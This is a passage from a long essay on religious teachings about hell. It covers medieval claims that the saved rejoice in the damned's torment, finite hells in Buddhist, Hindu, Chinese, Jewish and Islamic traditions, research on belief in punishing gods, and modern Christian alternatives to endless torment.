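Aquinas's argument against pity has a different weakness, because it treats pity as a wish to end the suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the mother of the serial killer Ted Bundy. She did not object to the severity of his punishment, but she wept and shook when a reporter asked whether she still supported him. She seems to have pitied her son without thinking he should be spared punishment. If a person can do that, accepting God's justice would not be enough to stop the saints from grieving.

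William Lane Craig, a contemporary defender of hell, has suggested instead that God could erase the saints' knowledge of the damned. The saints would then neither grieve for the damned nor enjoy their suffering, but someone whose whole family was lost might have to forget most of her life. God would still know, so he would face the same problem if he loves the damned. Many people would also doubt the value of happiness that depends on not knowing what has happened to one's children.

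Craig's suggestion also contradicts Gregory, Aquinas and Edwards. Craig assumes that knowing about hell would hurt the saints, but the other three all thought that seeing it would make the saints happier.

### Nietzsche's explanation

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche quoted Aquinas and Tertullian as evidence that Christian love had grown out of hatred. He called this hatred *ressentiment*, the stored-up resentment of people too weak to hit back. He argued that such people postpone their revenge to the next world and call it justice. He suggested that Christians should have written over the gate of paradise that eternal hate created it.

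Nietzsche's explanation fits Tertullian well. He belonged to a persecuted minority and wanted to see the persecutors burn in fires hotter than the ones they had used. It fits Aquinas and Edwards badly, because Aquinas belonged to the dominant church of his time, and the people Edwards described in hell were his listeners and their children. Nietzsche could reply that powerful Christians had inherited a doctrine that weak ones invented, but he would then need another reason why they kept it.

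Nietzsche also quoted only Aquinas's first step and left out the third, where Aquinas says that the saints don't rejoice in the punishment as such. Nietzsche did not think that only the weak enjoy the suffering of others, since he argued in the same book that cruelty had been one of humanity's great festive pleasures and that the strong had enjoyed it more openly.

### How the teaching faded

D. P. Walker, in *The Decline of Hell* (1964), traced how belief in eternal torment began to weaken in the seventeenth century. Many doubters kept quiet because they thought ordinary people would behave badly without the fear of hell. In a Latin treatise, the English clergyman Thomas Burnet (d. 1715) mocked the idea that the saints would enjoy the punishment of the damned, describing most of the human race burning on a stage before an audience of God and the angels. He also advised preachers to keep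 using the traditional language about hell with ordinary people.

The decline was uneven, since Edwards and Hopkins both wrote after Burnet's death. By 1878 the Anglican clergyman Frederic Farrar could call the idea an "abominable fancy" in a book of sermons. But Catholic Treasury Network's *The Saved and the Damned*, a modern digest of Aquinas, still teaches that the saints in a sense take joy in the pains of the damned.

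Part of the reason is probably the same change in feeling that made respectable people dislike public executions. The usual defence of hell also changed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justice was historically the most popular defence, while human freedom became more popular in the last century. The saints have a reason to approve if God punishes people because they deserve it, but if the damned have trapped themselves by rejecting a God who still loves them, their fate is a tragedy and rejoicing in it makes little sense.

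### Is this evidence that people valued suffering for its own sake?

The belief that the saved would enjoy the punishment of the damned is, in one respect, better evidence that people valued retribution for its own sake than judicial torture or public execution. Torture could produce a confession, and an execution could frighten a crowd. Neither purpose remains after the last judgment, yet the theologians who held this belief thought that perfectly good people would be glad to see the punishment continue.

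Gregory and Edwards thought the punishment still had one use, which was to make the saints more grateful. But an all-powerful God could surely make people grateful without punishing anyone, so it is hard to believe this was their main reason.

Theologians may also have held this view more because of an argument than because they wanted it to be true. If the saints are perfectly happy and know everything that happens in hell, it follows that hell cannot make them sad. Edwards gave this as his first proof that they would not grieve. Someone could reach that conclusion reluctantly, but neither Edwards's description of the shrieks of the damned nor Tertullian's of the burning charioteer sounds reluctant. The belief was also easy to hold because believers did not have to inflict the punishment themselves. Edwards also preached it to frighten his listeners into repenting.

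It is harder to know what ordinary believers felt. Gregory's teaching probably reached many of them, since *The Dialogues*, a chapter from a biography of Gregory, says that his book of that name did more than anything else to make him popular for several centuries. But Gregory and Edwards both raise objections to the teaching, which suggests that audiences resisted it. In Gregory's book, Peter asks how the saints can be holy if they do not pray for people in such torment. Edwards devoted a section of his sermon to the objection that only a "senseless and wicked spirit" could rejoice at damnation.

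Edwards's warnings also depended on ordinary affection. He asked his listeners how they would bear it if God sent them to the fire and they heard their own parents singing with joy. He told them that their parents would still not pity them after thousands of years. This could frighten people only if they expected sorrow and pity from their parents.

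## How common are hells across religions, and how long do they last?

Many religions teach that wrongdoers suffer terribly after death, but in most of them the suffering eventually ends. In Buddhist, Hindu and Chinese traditions, people leave hell and are reborn. Zoroastrians expect hell to be emptied when the world is renewed, and the rabbis of the Talmud taught that most sinners are punished for twelve months. Endless torment is the traditional teaching of Christianity and Islam, whose followers make up more than half of the world's people.

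| Tradition | Who suffers | Who or what punishes | What happens | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | People with enough bad karma, such as killers | Karma, with wardens who torture | Cutting, crushing, burning, freezing | Trillions of years or more, then rebirth |
| Hinduism | Serious wrongdoers | Yama, god of the dead, and his servants | Boiling in oil, beating, attacks by animals | Very long, then rebirth |
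| Chinese popular religion | Nearly everyone faces trial | Ten kings who act as magistrates | Sawing, boiling, mountains of knives | Into the third year after death in early versions, then rebirth |
| Zoroastrianism | People whose bad deeds outweigh their good ones | Divine judges, then demons | Darkness, stench, torture | Until the renewal of the world |
| Rabbinic Judaism | The wicked | God | Fire | Twelve months for most, far longer for a few |
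| Sunni Islam | Unbelievers and some sinful believers | God, through angels | Burning | Endless for unbelievers, temporary for believers |
| Ancient Egypt | People who fail the judgment, and the sun god's enemies | A court of gods, then monsters and demons | Devouring, beheading, burning | Ends in destruction |

### How the finite hells work

Buddhists worked out the longest finite sentences. The Indian monk Vasubandhu, who wrote in the fourth or fifth century, gave lifespans for eight hot hells, or *narakas*. He began with the lowest gods, for whom one day lasts 50 human years. They live for 500 years of 360 such days, or 9 million human years, and that whole lifespan is a single day in Saṃjīva, the mildest of the eight hells. People there live for 500 years of 360 days:

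500 × 360 × 9,000,000 = 1.62 trillion human years

In the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu's account, a stay in each hell from the second to the sixth is eight times as long as in the one before, reaching about 53 quadrillion years in the sixth. He measured stays in the last two hells in cosmic ages.

A finite hell can still be wildly disproportionate to the offence. In an early Buddhist story, a monk called Kokālika slanders two of the Buddha's leading disciples by accusing them of evil wishes, then dies and goes to hell. The Buddha says that if someone took one seed from a cartload of sesame every hundred years, the cart would be empty before a term in the Abbuda hell was over. Nine longer terms follow, each twenty times the one before, and Kokālika must serve the last, which is 512 billion times as long as the Abbuda term.

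Hindu texts often match the punishment to the offence. In the *Bhagavata Purana*, which describes 28 hells, Yama's servants boil people in oil for cooking animals alive. Souls later return to earth, often in a low or animal birth. The philosopher Madhva, who founded a school in southern India in the thirteenth century, was a rare exception in teaching that some souls are wicked by nature and will stay in darkness for ever.

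Chinese writers turned the underworld, Diyu, into a bureaucracy. In the medieval *Scripture on the Ten Kings*, a dead person appears before a new king every seventh day until the forty-ninth, then after a hundred days, after a year and in the third year. Relatives can help by making offerings on those dates. One court has a mirror that shows the dead their past deeds, so the king doesn't need to extract a confession. Later morality books added more offences, more tortures and longer terms.

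Zoroastrian ideas about hell seem to have softened over time. In the *Gathas*, the oldest hymns, the wicked are guests in the House of the Lie for ever. But in the *Bundahishn*, a much later work on creation and the end of the world, the dead rise and pass through a river of molten metal. The righteous feel it as warm milk, while the wicked burn until they are clean. Everyone then lives for ever.

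The rabbis disagreed about how long punishment lasts in Gehinnom, the Jewish place of punishment for the wicked. In the Mishnah, Rabbi Akiva gives the wicked twelve months, and another rabbi gives them only the weeks from Passover to Pentecost. In the Talmud, some sinners go down, cry out and come up again. Others burn for twelve months, and then a wind scatters their ashes under the feet of the righteous. Heretics, informers and a few others stay for generation after generation, and Gehinnom will wear out before they do. Mourners customarily say the Kaddish prayer for a parent for eleven months, because a full twelve would imply that the parent was wicked.

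Egyptian texts describe non-existence as a punishment after death, and Egyptians feared this "second death" above all. The gods weighed the dead person's heart against the feather of Maat, goddess of truth and order, and a monster that was part crocodile, part lion and part hippopotamus ate the hearts that failed. Paintings in royal tombs also show demons beheading the sun god's enemies and cooking them in cauldrons. The sun god passed through the underworld every night, so Egyptians may have believed that these punishments were repeated.

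Plato described both temporary and endless punishment after death. In his *Republic*, souls are punished ten times over for each wrong, which takes a thousand years, but a tyrant called Ardiaeus never gets out. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that incurable criminals suffer for ever as a warning to the other souls who arrive. Their torment could deter wrongdoing because new souls kept arriving in Plato's underworld and would live again.

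### Afterlives without punishment

In some traditions, conduct hardly affects the afterlife. In a Sumerian poem, the dead Enkidu reports that a man with seven sons lives well in the underworld and a man with one son weeps, because ghosts depended on their families' offerings. The early Hebrew Sheol held good and bad people alike. The Aztecs thought that a person's fate mostly depended on how they died, so warriors killed in battle joined the sun and most other people made a four-year journey to Mictlan, the land of the dead.

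*Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* suggests that early foragers may easily have imagined ancestral spirits and local gods with limited powers to watch people. Spirits who miss most of what people do would have trouble judging who deserves hell. Elaborate hells mostly come from literate societies with courts and prisons, but literate societies also left nearly all the detailed descriptions, so the pattern may partly reflect which beliefs were written down.

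### Karma and sentences

Karma works more like a law of nature than a court. In Jainism, another Indian religion with long but finite hells, karma is a fine matter that sticks to the soul, and no god judges anyone. Buddhists kept Yama, but in an early discourse Yama only questions the dead man and tells him that he did the evil himself and will experience its result. The wardens then drive red-hot stakes through the man's hands, feet and belly, and he cannot die until the result of his evil is exhausted.

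Vasubandhu doubted that hell's wardens were real. He argued that if they had been born there, they would feel its heat too and be in no state to torture anyone. He concluded that the victims all see the same tormentors because of their karma. Other Buddhist schools disagreed.

Under karma, a finite deed has a finite effect, so punishment ends without anyone showing mercy. A divine judge can pardon people or sentence them to endless punishment. There are exceptions to this pattern. Madhva believed in karma but taught that some souls are damned forever, and Rabbi Akiva believed in a divine judge but taught that the wicked spend twelve months in Gehenna. Belief in rebirth may matter as much, because it lets the punished go on to another life. In religions that teach a single life, theologians had to choose between release, destruction and endless punishment.

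Someone who believes in karma also has less reason to approve of what happens in hell than someone who believes God sentences people there, because karma works like a natural law, and people can believe in a natural law without thinking its effects are good. Chinese Buddhists told the story of the disciple Mulian, who went down to hell to free his mother. They also prayed to Dizang, who had vowed not to become a Buddha until the hells were empty. Aquinas, by contrast, held that the saints could not wish the damned released, because that would contradict God's sentence.

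Yet the torments are about equally extreme under both systems. Real torturers are limited because their victims die or go numb, but writers in several traditions imagined hells without this limit. In Saṃjīva, whose name means "reviving", a cool wind restores people who have been hacked to pieces. In Quran 4:56, God says he will replace the skins of unbelievers whenever they burn through, "so that they may taste the punishment".

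### Does the Fire end?

*A Muslim Conflict over Universal Salvation* (Hoover, 2015) describes mainstream Sunni doctrine as retributive. Sinful believers may spend time in Jahannam, the Fire, before they enter paradise, but unbelievers stay forever. Theologians supported this with Quranic verses and by claiming that all Muslims agreed on it, since such a consensus was binding in Sunni law.

Two scholars in fourteenth-century Damascus, Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, challenged the doctrine that hell is eternal. Both are best known today as authorities for strict Salafi Muslims, and modern militants have also drawn on Ibn Taymiyya. Ibn al-Qayyim had found a saying attributed to the caliph Umar that the people of the Fire would one day leave it, even if their time there matched the number of grains of sand at Alij, on the way to Mecca. He asked his teacher about it, and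 Ibn Taymiyya answered in his last work before his death in 1328.

Ibn Taymiyya pointed out that Quran 78:23 speaks of unbelievers staying in hell for "long stretches of time", and that 11:107 adds "except as your Lord wills". He read verses that say unbelievers will stay "forever" as meaning for as long as the punishment lasts. He accepted only the consensus of the earliest Muslims, and denied that they had agreed on this question. He also argued that God does everything for a wise purpose and that the purpose of punishment is to cleanse souls, so endless punishment could have no purpose.

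Ibn al-Qayyim developed this into a medical theory of hell, calling the Fire "the Great Remedy" and comparing God to a doctor who cauterises a patient again and again. He argued that endless punishment would benefit nobody, since God needs nothing and the people God loves gain nothing from it. Gregory and Edwards had a different view of what the blessed gain. Ibn al-Qayyim also argued that it would be unjust to punish unbelief for ever when it had lasted only a lifetime, an objection Augustine had tried to answer.

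In 1348 the chief judge Taqi al-Din al-Subki replied that Muslims had agreed the Fire was eternal and that anyone who denied it was an unbeliever. He thought scholars should reinterpret early sayings that conflicted with this consensus. Hoover notes that al-Subki did not engage with the arguments about mercy and purpose, and thinks al-Subki won through his influence. In his last book, Ibn al-Qayyim wrote that the Fire cannot cleanse a polytheist, just as the sea cannot cleanse a dog. Mohammad Hassan Khalil thinks Ibn al-Qayyim was only being careful and had not changed his mind. If he had, the comparison would justify keeping polytheists out of paradise, but not burning them forever.

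The dispute over how long the Fire lasts has never quite ended. Ibn al-Wazir (d. 1436) declined to take a position (Hoover 2016, *Withholding Judgment on Islamic Universalism*). In 1990 the Saudi scholar Ali al-Harbi argued that Ibn Taymiyya could never have held that the Fire would end, but a Saudi publisher printed Ibn Taymiyya's treatise on the question in 1995. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the most influential Sunni preachers of recent decades, endorsed Ibn al-Qayyim's arguments in 2002 and 2003.

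### Why beliefs in punishing gods may spread

According to the supernatural-punishment hypothesis, people who expect gods or spirits to punish them cheat less, and groups whose members cheat less grow at the expense of others. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan has argued that powerful moralising gods helped societies become large. If he is right, such beliefs should change behaviour and appear before large societies do.

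Evidence that belief in moralistic gods increases cooperation is mixed. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues ran interviews and economic experiments with nearly 600 people in places from Vanuatu to Siberia, and Purzycki told PsyPost that belief in gods who know what people do and punish wrongs can contribute to cooperation. But *Gods are watching and so what?*, a later analysis of games in up to 15 societies, found that people who thought their god cared about morality did not reliably cooperate more.

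*Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (Watts, Greenhill and colleagues, 2015) examined whether belief in supernatural punishment and supreme moralising gods came before or after political complexity in traditional cultures of Austronesia, which stretches from Madagascar to Easter Island. Related cultures inherit beliefs from common ancestors, so counting each as an independent case would exaggerate the evidence. The researchers therefore placed the cultures on a family tree built from their languages and estimated which traits had probably come first. According to Nautilus' *Which comes first big cities or big gods*, 37 of the 96 cultures believed in some form of supernatural punishment, 22 had complex political systems and 6 had a supreme moralising god. Supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity and supreme gods after it, though the second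 result rests on only six cases. Supernatural punishment here also includes illness sent by ancestors, so the study provides little evidence about hells.

In a 2019 study in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used records of 414 societies in 30 regions around the world, covering 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. They concluded that moralising gods appeared only after societies had grown past about a million people.

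Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, then found that 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 percent, had been blank. Whitehouse's team had counted every blank as a society without moralising gods. Most blanks came from small societies without writing, so moralising gods may have appeared earlier than the data showed. In Hawaii, for example, the data first recorded them when Europeans arrived and wrote about them. When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance back by one century in each region, the result reversed and the gods came before the main growth in social complexity.

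Whitehouse's team retracted the article and later published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, maintaining that the main findings had not significantly changed. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, argue that warfare and plentiful resources drove both complex societies and moralising religion. Norenzayan was one of Beheim's co-authors, so both teams had theories to defend. The criticism of the blanks is still sound, but it mainly shows that the early record is too thin to settle whether complex societies or moralising religion came first.

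Jackson, Caluori and colleagues, in *Tight Cultures and Vengeful Gods*, asked why individuals would accept such beliefs. They proposed that disasters, disease and scarcity make societies "tighter", meaning stricter about norms, and that people in strict societies want rule-breakers punished and so find a punishing god appealing. They ran five studies in the United States:

- In American books from 1800 to 2000, a rise in words such as "comply" and "enforce" tended to come a few years before a rise in citations of Bible chapters about God's wrath. The reverse also happened.
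- The researchers told some of 1,000 religious Americans that their country owed its success to law and order, and told others that it owed it to freedom. The law-and-order group rated punitive traits in God as slightly more important, at 3.99 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale.
- They asked 1,832 Christians to imagine belonging to a fictional people, the Tekki. Belief in a punitive God averaged 4.74 when the Tekki had strict norms and 1.97 when they had loose ones.
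- Across 48 states, Christians in stricter states believed in hell more firmly. Allowing for strictness roughly halved the link between hell and hazards such as disease and poverty.
- Among 384 Christians, those who imagined a future America facing disaster and shortages believed in a more punitive God than those who imagined a safe one, at 4.08 against 3.31.

The Tekki result is by far the largest but probably the least informative. Participants answered as members of the imaginary society, so they may have been guessing what god a strict people would worship. The second study is better evidence of a real change in attitude, but its effect was small. All the participants were Americans, and nearly all were Christian.

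### Does a useful belief show a wish for suffering?

Belief in hell could have spread because it benefited groups by deterring people, even if their members believed only because their parents and scriptures taught it. Jackson and colleagues compare this to cooking with spices, which may have spread because spices kill microbes, though cooks use them because they taste good.

The wish to punish seems to explain part of the appeal. In the law-and-order experiment, it accounted for about 30% of the effect on people's view of God. But the researchers measured it by asking whether lawbreakers should be punished harshly and whether they should be reported to the police, and someone who only wanted less crime could say yes to both.

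Deterrence can explain why the torments of hell are so vivid, but hardly why they should be endless, since anyone undeterred by 1.62 trillion years of being hacked to pieces is unlikely to be deterred by a longer term. It also fits badly with hells for unbelievers, who do not expect to go there. Such a hell might still stop believers from leaving the faith, which may be why the rabbis gave heretics such long terms. Otherwise, a hell for outsiders looks more like a wish to see enemies suffer, such as Tertullian's hope of seeing his persecutors burn.

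Ibn al-Qayyim applied something like the test of persistence to Islam, his own religion, by asking what good the punishment would do once it had cleansed everyone. He found none and concluded that God would stop it. Al-Subki disagreed, but he defended an endless Fire on the basis of scripture and consensus, so he could have believed in it without wanting anyone to be there.

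## What have believers put in place of endless torment?

Christians who reject endless torment have mostly turned to one of three other doctrines. Universalists think that everyone will eventually be saved, perhaps after a painful but limited hell. Annihilationists think that the damned eventually cease to exist. On the free-choice view, hell lasts as long as people refuse God, who allows it but does not impose it. All three drop the idea that God should hurt people for ever because they deserve it, although many annihilationists still believe in limited retribution. Most churches have changed their explanation of hell more than their official teaching on how long it lasts.

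### Universalism

Origen of Alexandria (c. 185–c. 253), the leading Christian scholar of his century, expected every soul to return to God in the end. He relied on Paul's promise that God will finally be "all in all", which he thought could not come true while any creature remained evil. Gregory of Nyssa (c. 335–c. 395), a bishop in what is now Turkey, agreed, and denied that God makes sinners suffer out of hatred or revenge. He compared the purification of a soul to dragging a mud-caked rope through a narrow hole. A muddier rope is scraped harder, and in the same way the worst people suffer most.

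Gregory of Nyssa's hell is roughly proportionate to sin, but the pain is a side effect of cleansing the soul, and God has no use for it once the soul is clean. The trouble with a hell meant to cure people is that what they deserve no longer limits their suffering. Someone whose sins deserve ten years might need a thousand to change, and the treatment would continue until they did.

In 543 the emperor Justinian condemned anyone who said that the punishment of the wicked would end. A list of fifteen further condemnations is linked to the Second Council of Constantinople ten years later, but historians doubt how much it settles. It does not appear in the surviving records of the council's sessions, and the bishops may have approved it before they formally met. It also condemned a specific theory, popular among some monks in Palestine, that souls had existed before their bodies and would return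 to their original state. Gregory rejected that theory, and no council ever condemned him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the council condemned universalism, but adds that this committed the Church only to a permanent division between the saved and the lost, not to conscious torment.

The American philosopher Thomas Talbott, who wrote that entry, organises the modern debate around three claims that cannot all be true:

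1. God wants to save every human being.
2. God succeeds in saving everyone he wants to save.
3. Some people are never saved.

Augustine rejected the claim that God wants to save everyone. The First Letter to Timothy says that God wants all people to be saved, but he took "all people" to mean some people from every kind of group. Arminians, named after the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius (1560–1609), reject the claim that God will save everyone he wants to save, because they think people can refuse him. Universalists reject the claim that some people will never be saved. Talbott points out that universalists can borrow the Arminians' biblical case that God wants to save everyone and the Augustinians' case that God's will to save cannot be defeated. But universalists must also answer the evidence that each camp has collected against the other, so their case isn't as strong as the two cases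 added together.

The philosopher James Rooney, who defends damnation in *'Hell? Yes!'*, objects to Talbott's remark that God's love is "defeated" if anyone is lost. Rooney thinks God wants people to be united with him if they are willing, so an unwilling person does not frustrate that wish. This is still the Arminian answer, since God would have preferred everyone to be willing, but it shows that giving up the second claim need not make God look weak.

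David Bentley Hart, an American Orthodox theologian, made a more aggressive case in *That All Shall Be Saved* (2019). He argues that God created the world freely and from nothing, knowing how it would end, so whatever God foresaw and went ahead with is part of what he chose. God therefore cannot merely permit a person's damnation. Rooney answers with an imaginary man, Jim, whom God tries to win over at every moment and who always refuses. Rooney argues that God did not create Jim in order to damn him, even if God knew what Jim would do.

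Rooney seems right about God's intentions, but a father who leaves a gate open beside a cliff is still to blame if his child falls, even if he hoped it wouldn't happen. Rooney adds that we have no obvious duty to stop other people from forming bad attitudes. That may excuse God for allowing Jim's hatred, but letting Jim suffer for it without end requires a stronger reason.

In *The Devil's Redemption* (2018), the historian Michael McClymond attacked universalism by tracing it to the gnostics, religious groups that the early Church rejected. Hart's argument about creation does not depend on gnostic ideas, even if McClymond is right about where universalism came from.

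### Annihilationism

The New Testament often says that the wicked will perish, die or be destroyed. In Matthew 10:28 Jesus tells his disciples to fear the one who can destroy both soul and body in hell. Edward Fudge, a Texas lawyer and Bible scholar, collected such texts in *The Fire That Consumes* (1982) and argued that they mean the wicked will literally be destroyed. He thought Christians had read endless suffering into these texts because they had absorbed the Greek belief that souls cannot die.

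Fudge took "eternal" in "eternal punishment" to describe the punishment's result. The Letter to the Hebrews, for example, uses "eternal redemption" for the lasting result of something its author thought Christ had done once. The hardest text for Fudge is Revelation 14, where the smoke of the damned rises for ever. Annihilationists reply that the image comes from Isaiah's prophecy against the land of Edom, which is not still burning. This explains the smoke, but it is less convincing as an account of the next words, that the damned have no rest day or night.

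The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what it considers the best philosophical argument for annihilationism. Traditional believers hold that everything depends on God to exist from moment to moment. If hell is complete separation from God, nobody could exist there. The argument proves little to anyone who thinks the damned are cut off from God's friendship but not from his power.

Annihilationists also have to explain how ceasing to exist can match the "eternal punishment" of Matthew 25. Many say it is an infinite penalty because the dead person loses an infinite future. If a year in heaven is worth some fixed amount, the loss grows without limit, just as the pain of an endless hell does. Courts reason similarly when they treat execution as worse than life imprisonment, although the executed person suffers for less time.

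If annihilation is an infinite penalty, it seems as disproportionate to a finite sin as endless torment. Annihilationists can answer that nobody was owed eternal life, so God is withholding a gift, not taking away a possession. This is a fair reply, though it makes annihilation sound less like a punishment. They can also say that the loss is infinite but the suffering is not. Some think God first makes the damned suffer for a limited time. That would let him match each person's total suffering to their sins, which is impossible in an endless hell.

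This is the most retributive of the three doctrines. A strict retributivist could accept it by giving up only the infinite-offence argument, without changing his view of desert.

### Hell as a free choice

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, expressed the free-choice view in *The Problem of Pain* (1940), writing that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside". In his story *The Great Divorce*, a bus takes the damned to the edge of heaven, where they may stay if they wish, but most go back. One refuses to stay because a murderer he knew has been forgiven and lives there, while he sees himself as a decent man who has only ever asked for his rights.

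The argument behind the story is that God wants people to love him, and nobody can love under compulsion. People shape their characters through their choices, and a spiteful person would be miserable anywhere. God could rewrite such a person's character, but the love that followed would not really be theirs. In *Hell: The Logic of Damnation* (1992), Jerry Walls describes the damned as people who have decisively chosen evil. In *The Problem of Hell*, Kvanvig argued against the retributive account and held that God allows hell out of love. He also thinks some people might freely choose to stop existing.

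If that is possible, it is hard to see why God would keep anyone in misery who wanted to end it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several reasons. Perhaps existence is always good for a person, though most people can imagine a fate worse than death. Perhaps God keeps the damned alive in the hope that they will repent, as we would stop a depressed teenager from killing herself. But then hell may be temporary, and it works much like purgatory, the state in which Catholics believe saved souls are made ready for heaven. If there is no hope that the damned will repent, God has no reason to refuse their wish to end their misery. Either way, the free-choice view does not lead naturally to endless suffering, and people who start from it tend to move towards one of the other two doctrines.

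### Could anyone refuse for ever?

Talbott's main objection is a dilemma. If a person fully understands what union with God and separation from him are like, choosing misery over bliss would be too irrational to count as a free choice. If she does not, she has rejected only a caricature, and God can go on correcting her mistakes. In 2021 the philosopher Laura Ekstrom used a similar argument against the existence of God. She reasoned that if hell exists, it must be the fault of either the damned person or God. It cannot be the person's fault, because nobody with enough information could do anything that merits hell, and it cannot be God's, because a being at fault would not be God.

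Walls concedes that nobody could choose evil while fully aware that God is the source of happiness. He thinks that the damned have deceived themselves, can hold on to the deception for ever, and would lose their freedom if God removed it by force. But teaching someone the truth does not usually violate their freedom. Talbott compares God's options to those of someone watching a man about to leap from the Empire State Building. Making the man float down like a feather would interfere with his choice as surely as changing his mind would. If God respects the choice to live without him, he must let people find out what that life is like, and Talbott thinks that finding out would cure them of their deception.

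Rooney rejects the assumption that we must be fully informed to be responsible. Someone who chooses water has chosen not to drink milk, even if he never thought of milk. In the same way, a person who commits a serious sin has turned away from God, even if he didn't mean to. A man who commits a sexual assault rarely understands everything it will do to his victim, but his failure to care is part of his guilt and doesn't excuse him.

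The assault example is convincing, but it shows only that an ill-informed person can be guilty, not that he can be guilty enough to justify an endless penalty. The water drinker, too, has not agreed to go without milk for ever. Rooney would say that the damned stay in hell because they persist, not because of one choice. He also says that Christians who hold the traditional view of sin have "Moorean" reasons for it, because they can be surer of it than of any premise in Talbott's argument. The term refers to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any sceptic's argument against it. This may be a good reason for such Christians to keep their belief, but it gives others no reason to share it.

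The philosopher Eric Reitan argues that it is practically impossible for a damned person to refuse to repent forever. If she has an even chance of repenting each time God offers the opportunity, the chance that she refuses twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. In an endless hell, there is no limit to the number of offers.

Talbott considers the reply that sinners harden. He answers that if repentance remains possible, Reitan is right, and if it does not, the damned are no longer free. But repentance could remain possible and some people might still never repent. Suppose each refusal halves the chance of repenting next time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. About 29 percent of such people would never repent, however many offers they had. If the chance fell more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, everybody would eventually repent. Reitan's argument therefore depends on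 how fast people harden, and on whether God may slow the hardening. Since Reitan thinks God can keep dispelling a sinner's illusions, he has some reason to expect the chance to stay high.

### Was the change a moral one?

People hold these doctrines partly because of how they interpret the Bible, but many have also said that endless torment is morally unbearable. John Stott, a leading evangelical Anglican, wrote in 1988 that he found the idea emotionally "intolerable". He added that emotions are an unreliable guide to truth, and tentatively argued from the Bible that the damned are annihilated. George MacDonald, the Scottish novelist and preacher whom Lewis considered his teacher, went further and attacked retribution itself. "Suffering weighs nothing at all against sin," he wrote in 1889. He thought that justice required the sinner to repent and God to repair the harm, which God could do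 even for murder by raising the dead.

*Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*, an encyclopedia article, reports that hell has lost credibility among believers as well as unbelievers, largely because many find it morally implausible. Some traditionalists think believers got this feeling from a secular society. In *The Hell of Non-Being*, Blackman asks whether it comes from an "increasingly anti-Christian society" and the cultured people who despise Christianity. Outside opinion has probably encouraged the change. But Gregory of Nyssa did not live in a secular society, and Augustine was already arguing with fellow Christians whom he considered too tender-hearted.

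### What churches teach now

Catholic teaching has adopted the language of free choice without giving up endless punishment. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines hell as a state of "definitive self-exclusion" from God and says that God predestines nobody to go there. It also affirms that hell is eternal and that people who die in mortal sin suffer its punishments, including "eternal fire", immediately after death. The chief punishment is separation from God.

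The Catholic Church has never declared that any particular human being is in hell, so Catholics may hope that it is empty. Pope Francis said in January 2024 that he liked to think so, but stressed that this was his own view, not dogma. Others resist this hope. Catholic Answers, an American organisation that defends Catholic teaching, argues that the Catechism's prayer for everyone to be saved most likely concerns people who are still alive.

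According to Brown, in *Church elders pour cold water on hellfire and damnation*, the Church of England's Doctrine Commission described hell in its 1995 report, *The Mystery of Salvation*, as a final choice against God that ends in "total non-being". The report added that only God knows whether anybody makes that choice, and said that traditional teaching about hellfire had "made God into a sadistic monster and left searing psychological scars on many". The commission also rejected any guarantee that all will be saved because, as its chairman said in Anglican Communion News Service's *England* (1996), installing anyone in heaven by compulsion contradicts the nature of love.

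The commission's report combines annihilation with free choice and leaves very little retribution. But the report does not bind Anglicans, and the Athanasian Creed, which sends evildoers into "everlasting fire", is still in the Book of Common Prayer. Blackman complained in an evangelical journal that the report had left out God's anger. He pointed to the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, where God repays with affliction those who afflict the Church.

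Evangelicals have moved less, and they disagree with one another. Christianity Today (2000) lists Stott and Michael Green among the evangelical Anglicans who favoured annihilation, and J. I. Packer among those who opposed it. *The Nature of Hell* (2000), a report by a commission of Britain's Evangelical Alliance, found universalism "inconsistent with evangelical faith", as Christianity Today reported, but recognised annihilationism as a significant minority view among evangelicals. In 2011 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passed a resolution affirming "eternal, conscious punishment".

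A few churches officially teach annihilationism, most notably the Seventh-day Adventists, who have more than 20 million members. Hardly any officially teach universalism. The change is clearer among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the vast majority of Christian philosophers who have written on hell in recent decades think God's love extends to everyone equally, a view that rules out Augustine's account.

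On a podcast released on 6 December 2025, the actor Kirk Cameron and his son James discussed annihilationism, the view that the damned cease to exist, and Cameron said he found the idea attractive. Other evangelicals criticised him sharply. Robinson (2026), in *Hell Is for Real*, prayed that God would change Cameron's mind and argued that Jonathan Edwards could never have preached "Sinners in the Hands of an Angry God" as an annihilationist. Listeners groaned and fainted when Edwards preached that sermon in 1741. Robinson is probably right about the sermon, but his argument is about how well endless torment frightens people into repenting. That is a practical reason to preach the doctrine, and it is no evidence that the doctrine is true or just.

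A few Christians have gone further than Cameron. In *Jen Hatmaker says she no longer believes in Hell*, Gryboski reported in August 2026 that the bestselling American author had given up the doctrine altogether, a year after she stopped going to church. Cameron stayed in his church and organised "Hellgate", a two-and-a-half-hour discussion between defenders of annihilationism and of endless torment. He told ChurchLeaders, in *‘Hellgate’: Kirk Cameron Says He ‘Caught Hell’ Over Eternal Conscious Torment Debate*, that annihilationists had been eager to take part, while traditionalists had been much readier to criticise him than to defend their view in public.

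## Do people want wrongdoers to suffer, and how many would make it endless?

Most people want wrongdoers to suffer for what they did, even when the punishment will prevent nothing, but they usually want the suffering to be limited. The evidence for the first claim is good, since psychologists have removed the practical reasons for punishing and found that people punish anyway. It is much harder to say how many would make the suffering endless. In a survey of six countries, between about one in ten and one in four people consistently supported creating a hell, but they were answering some very strange questions online.

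### Which facts change a sentence?

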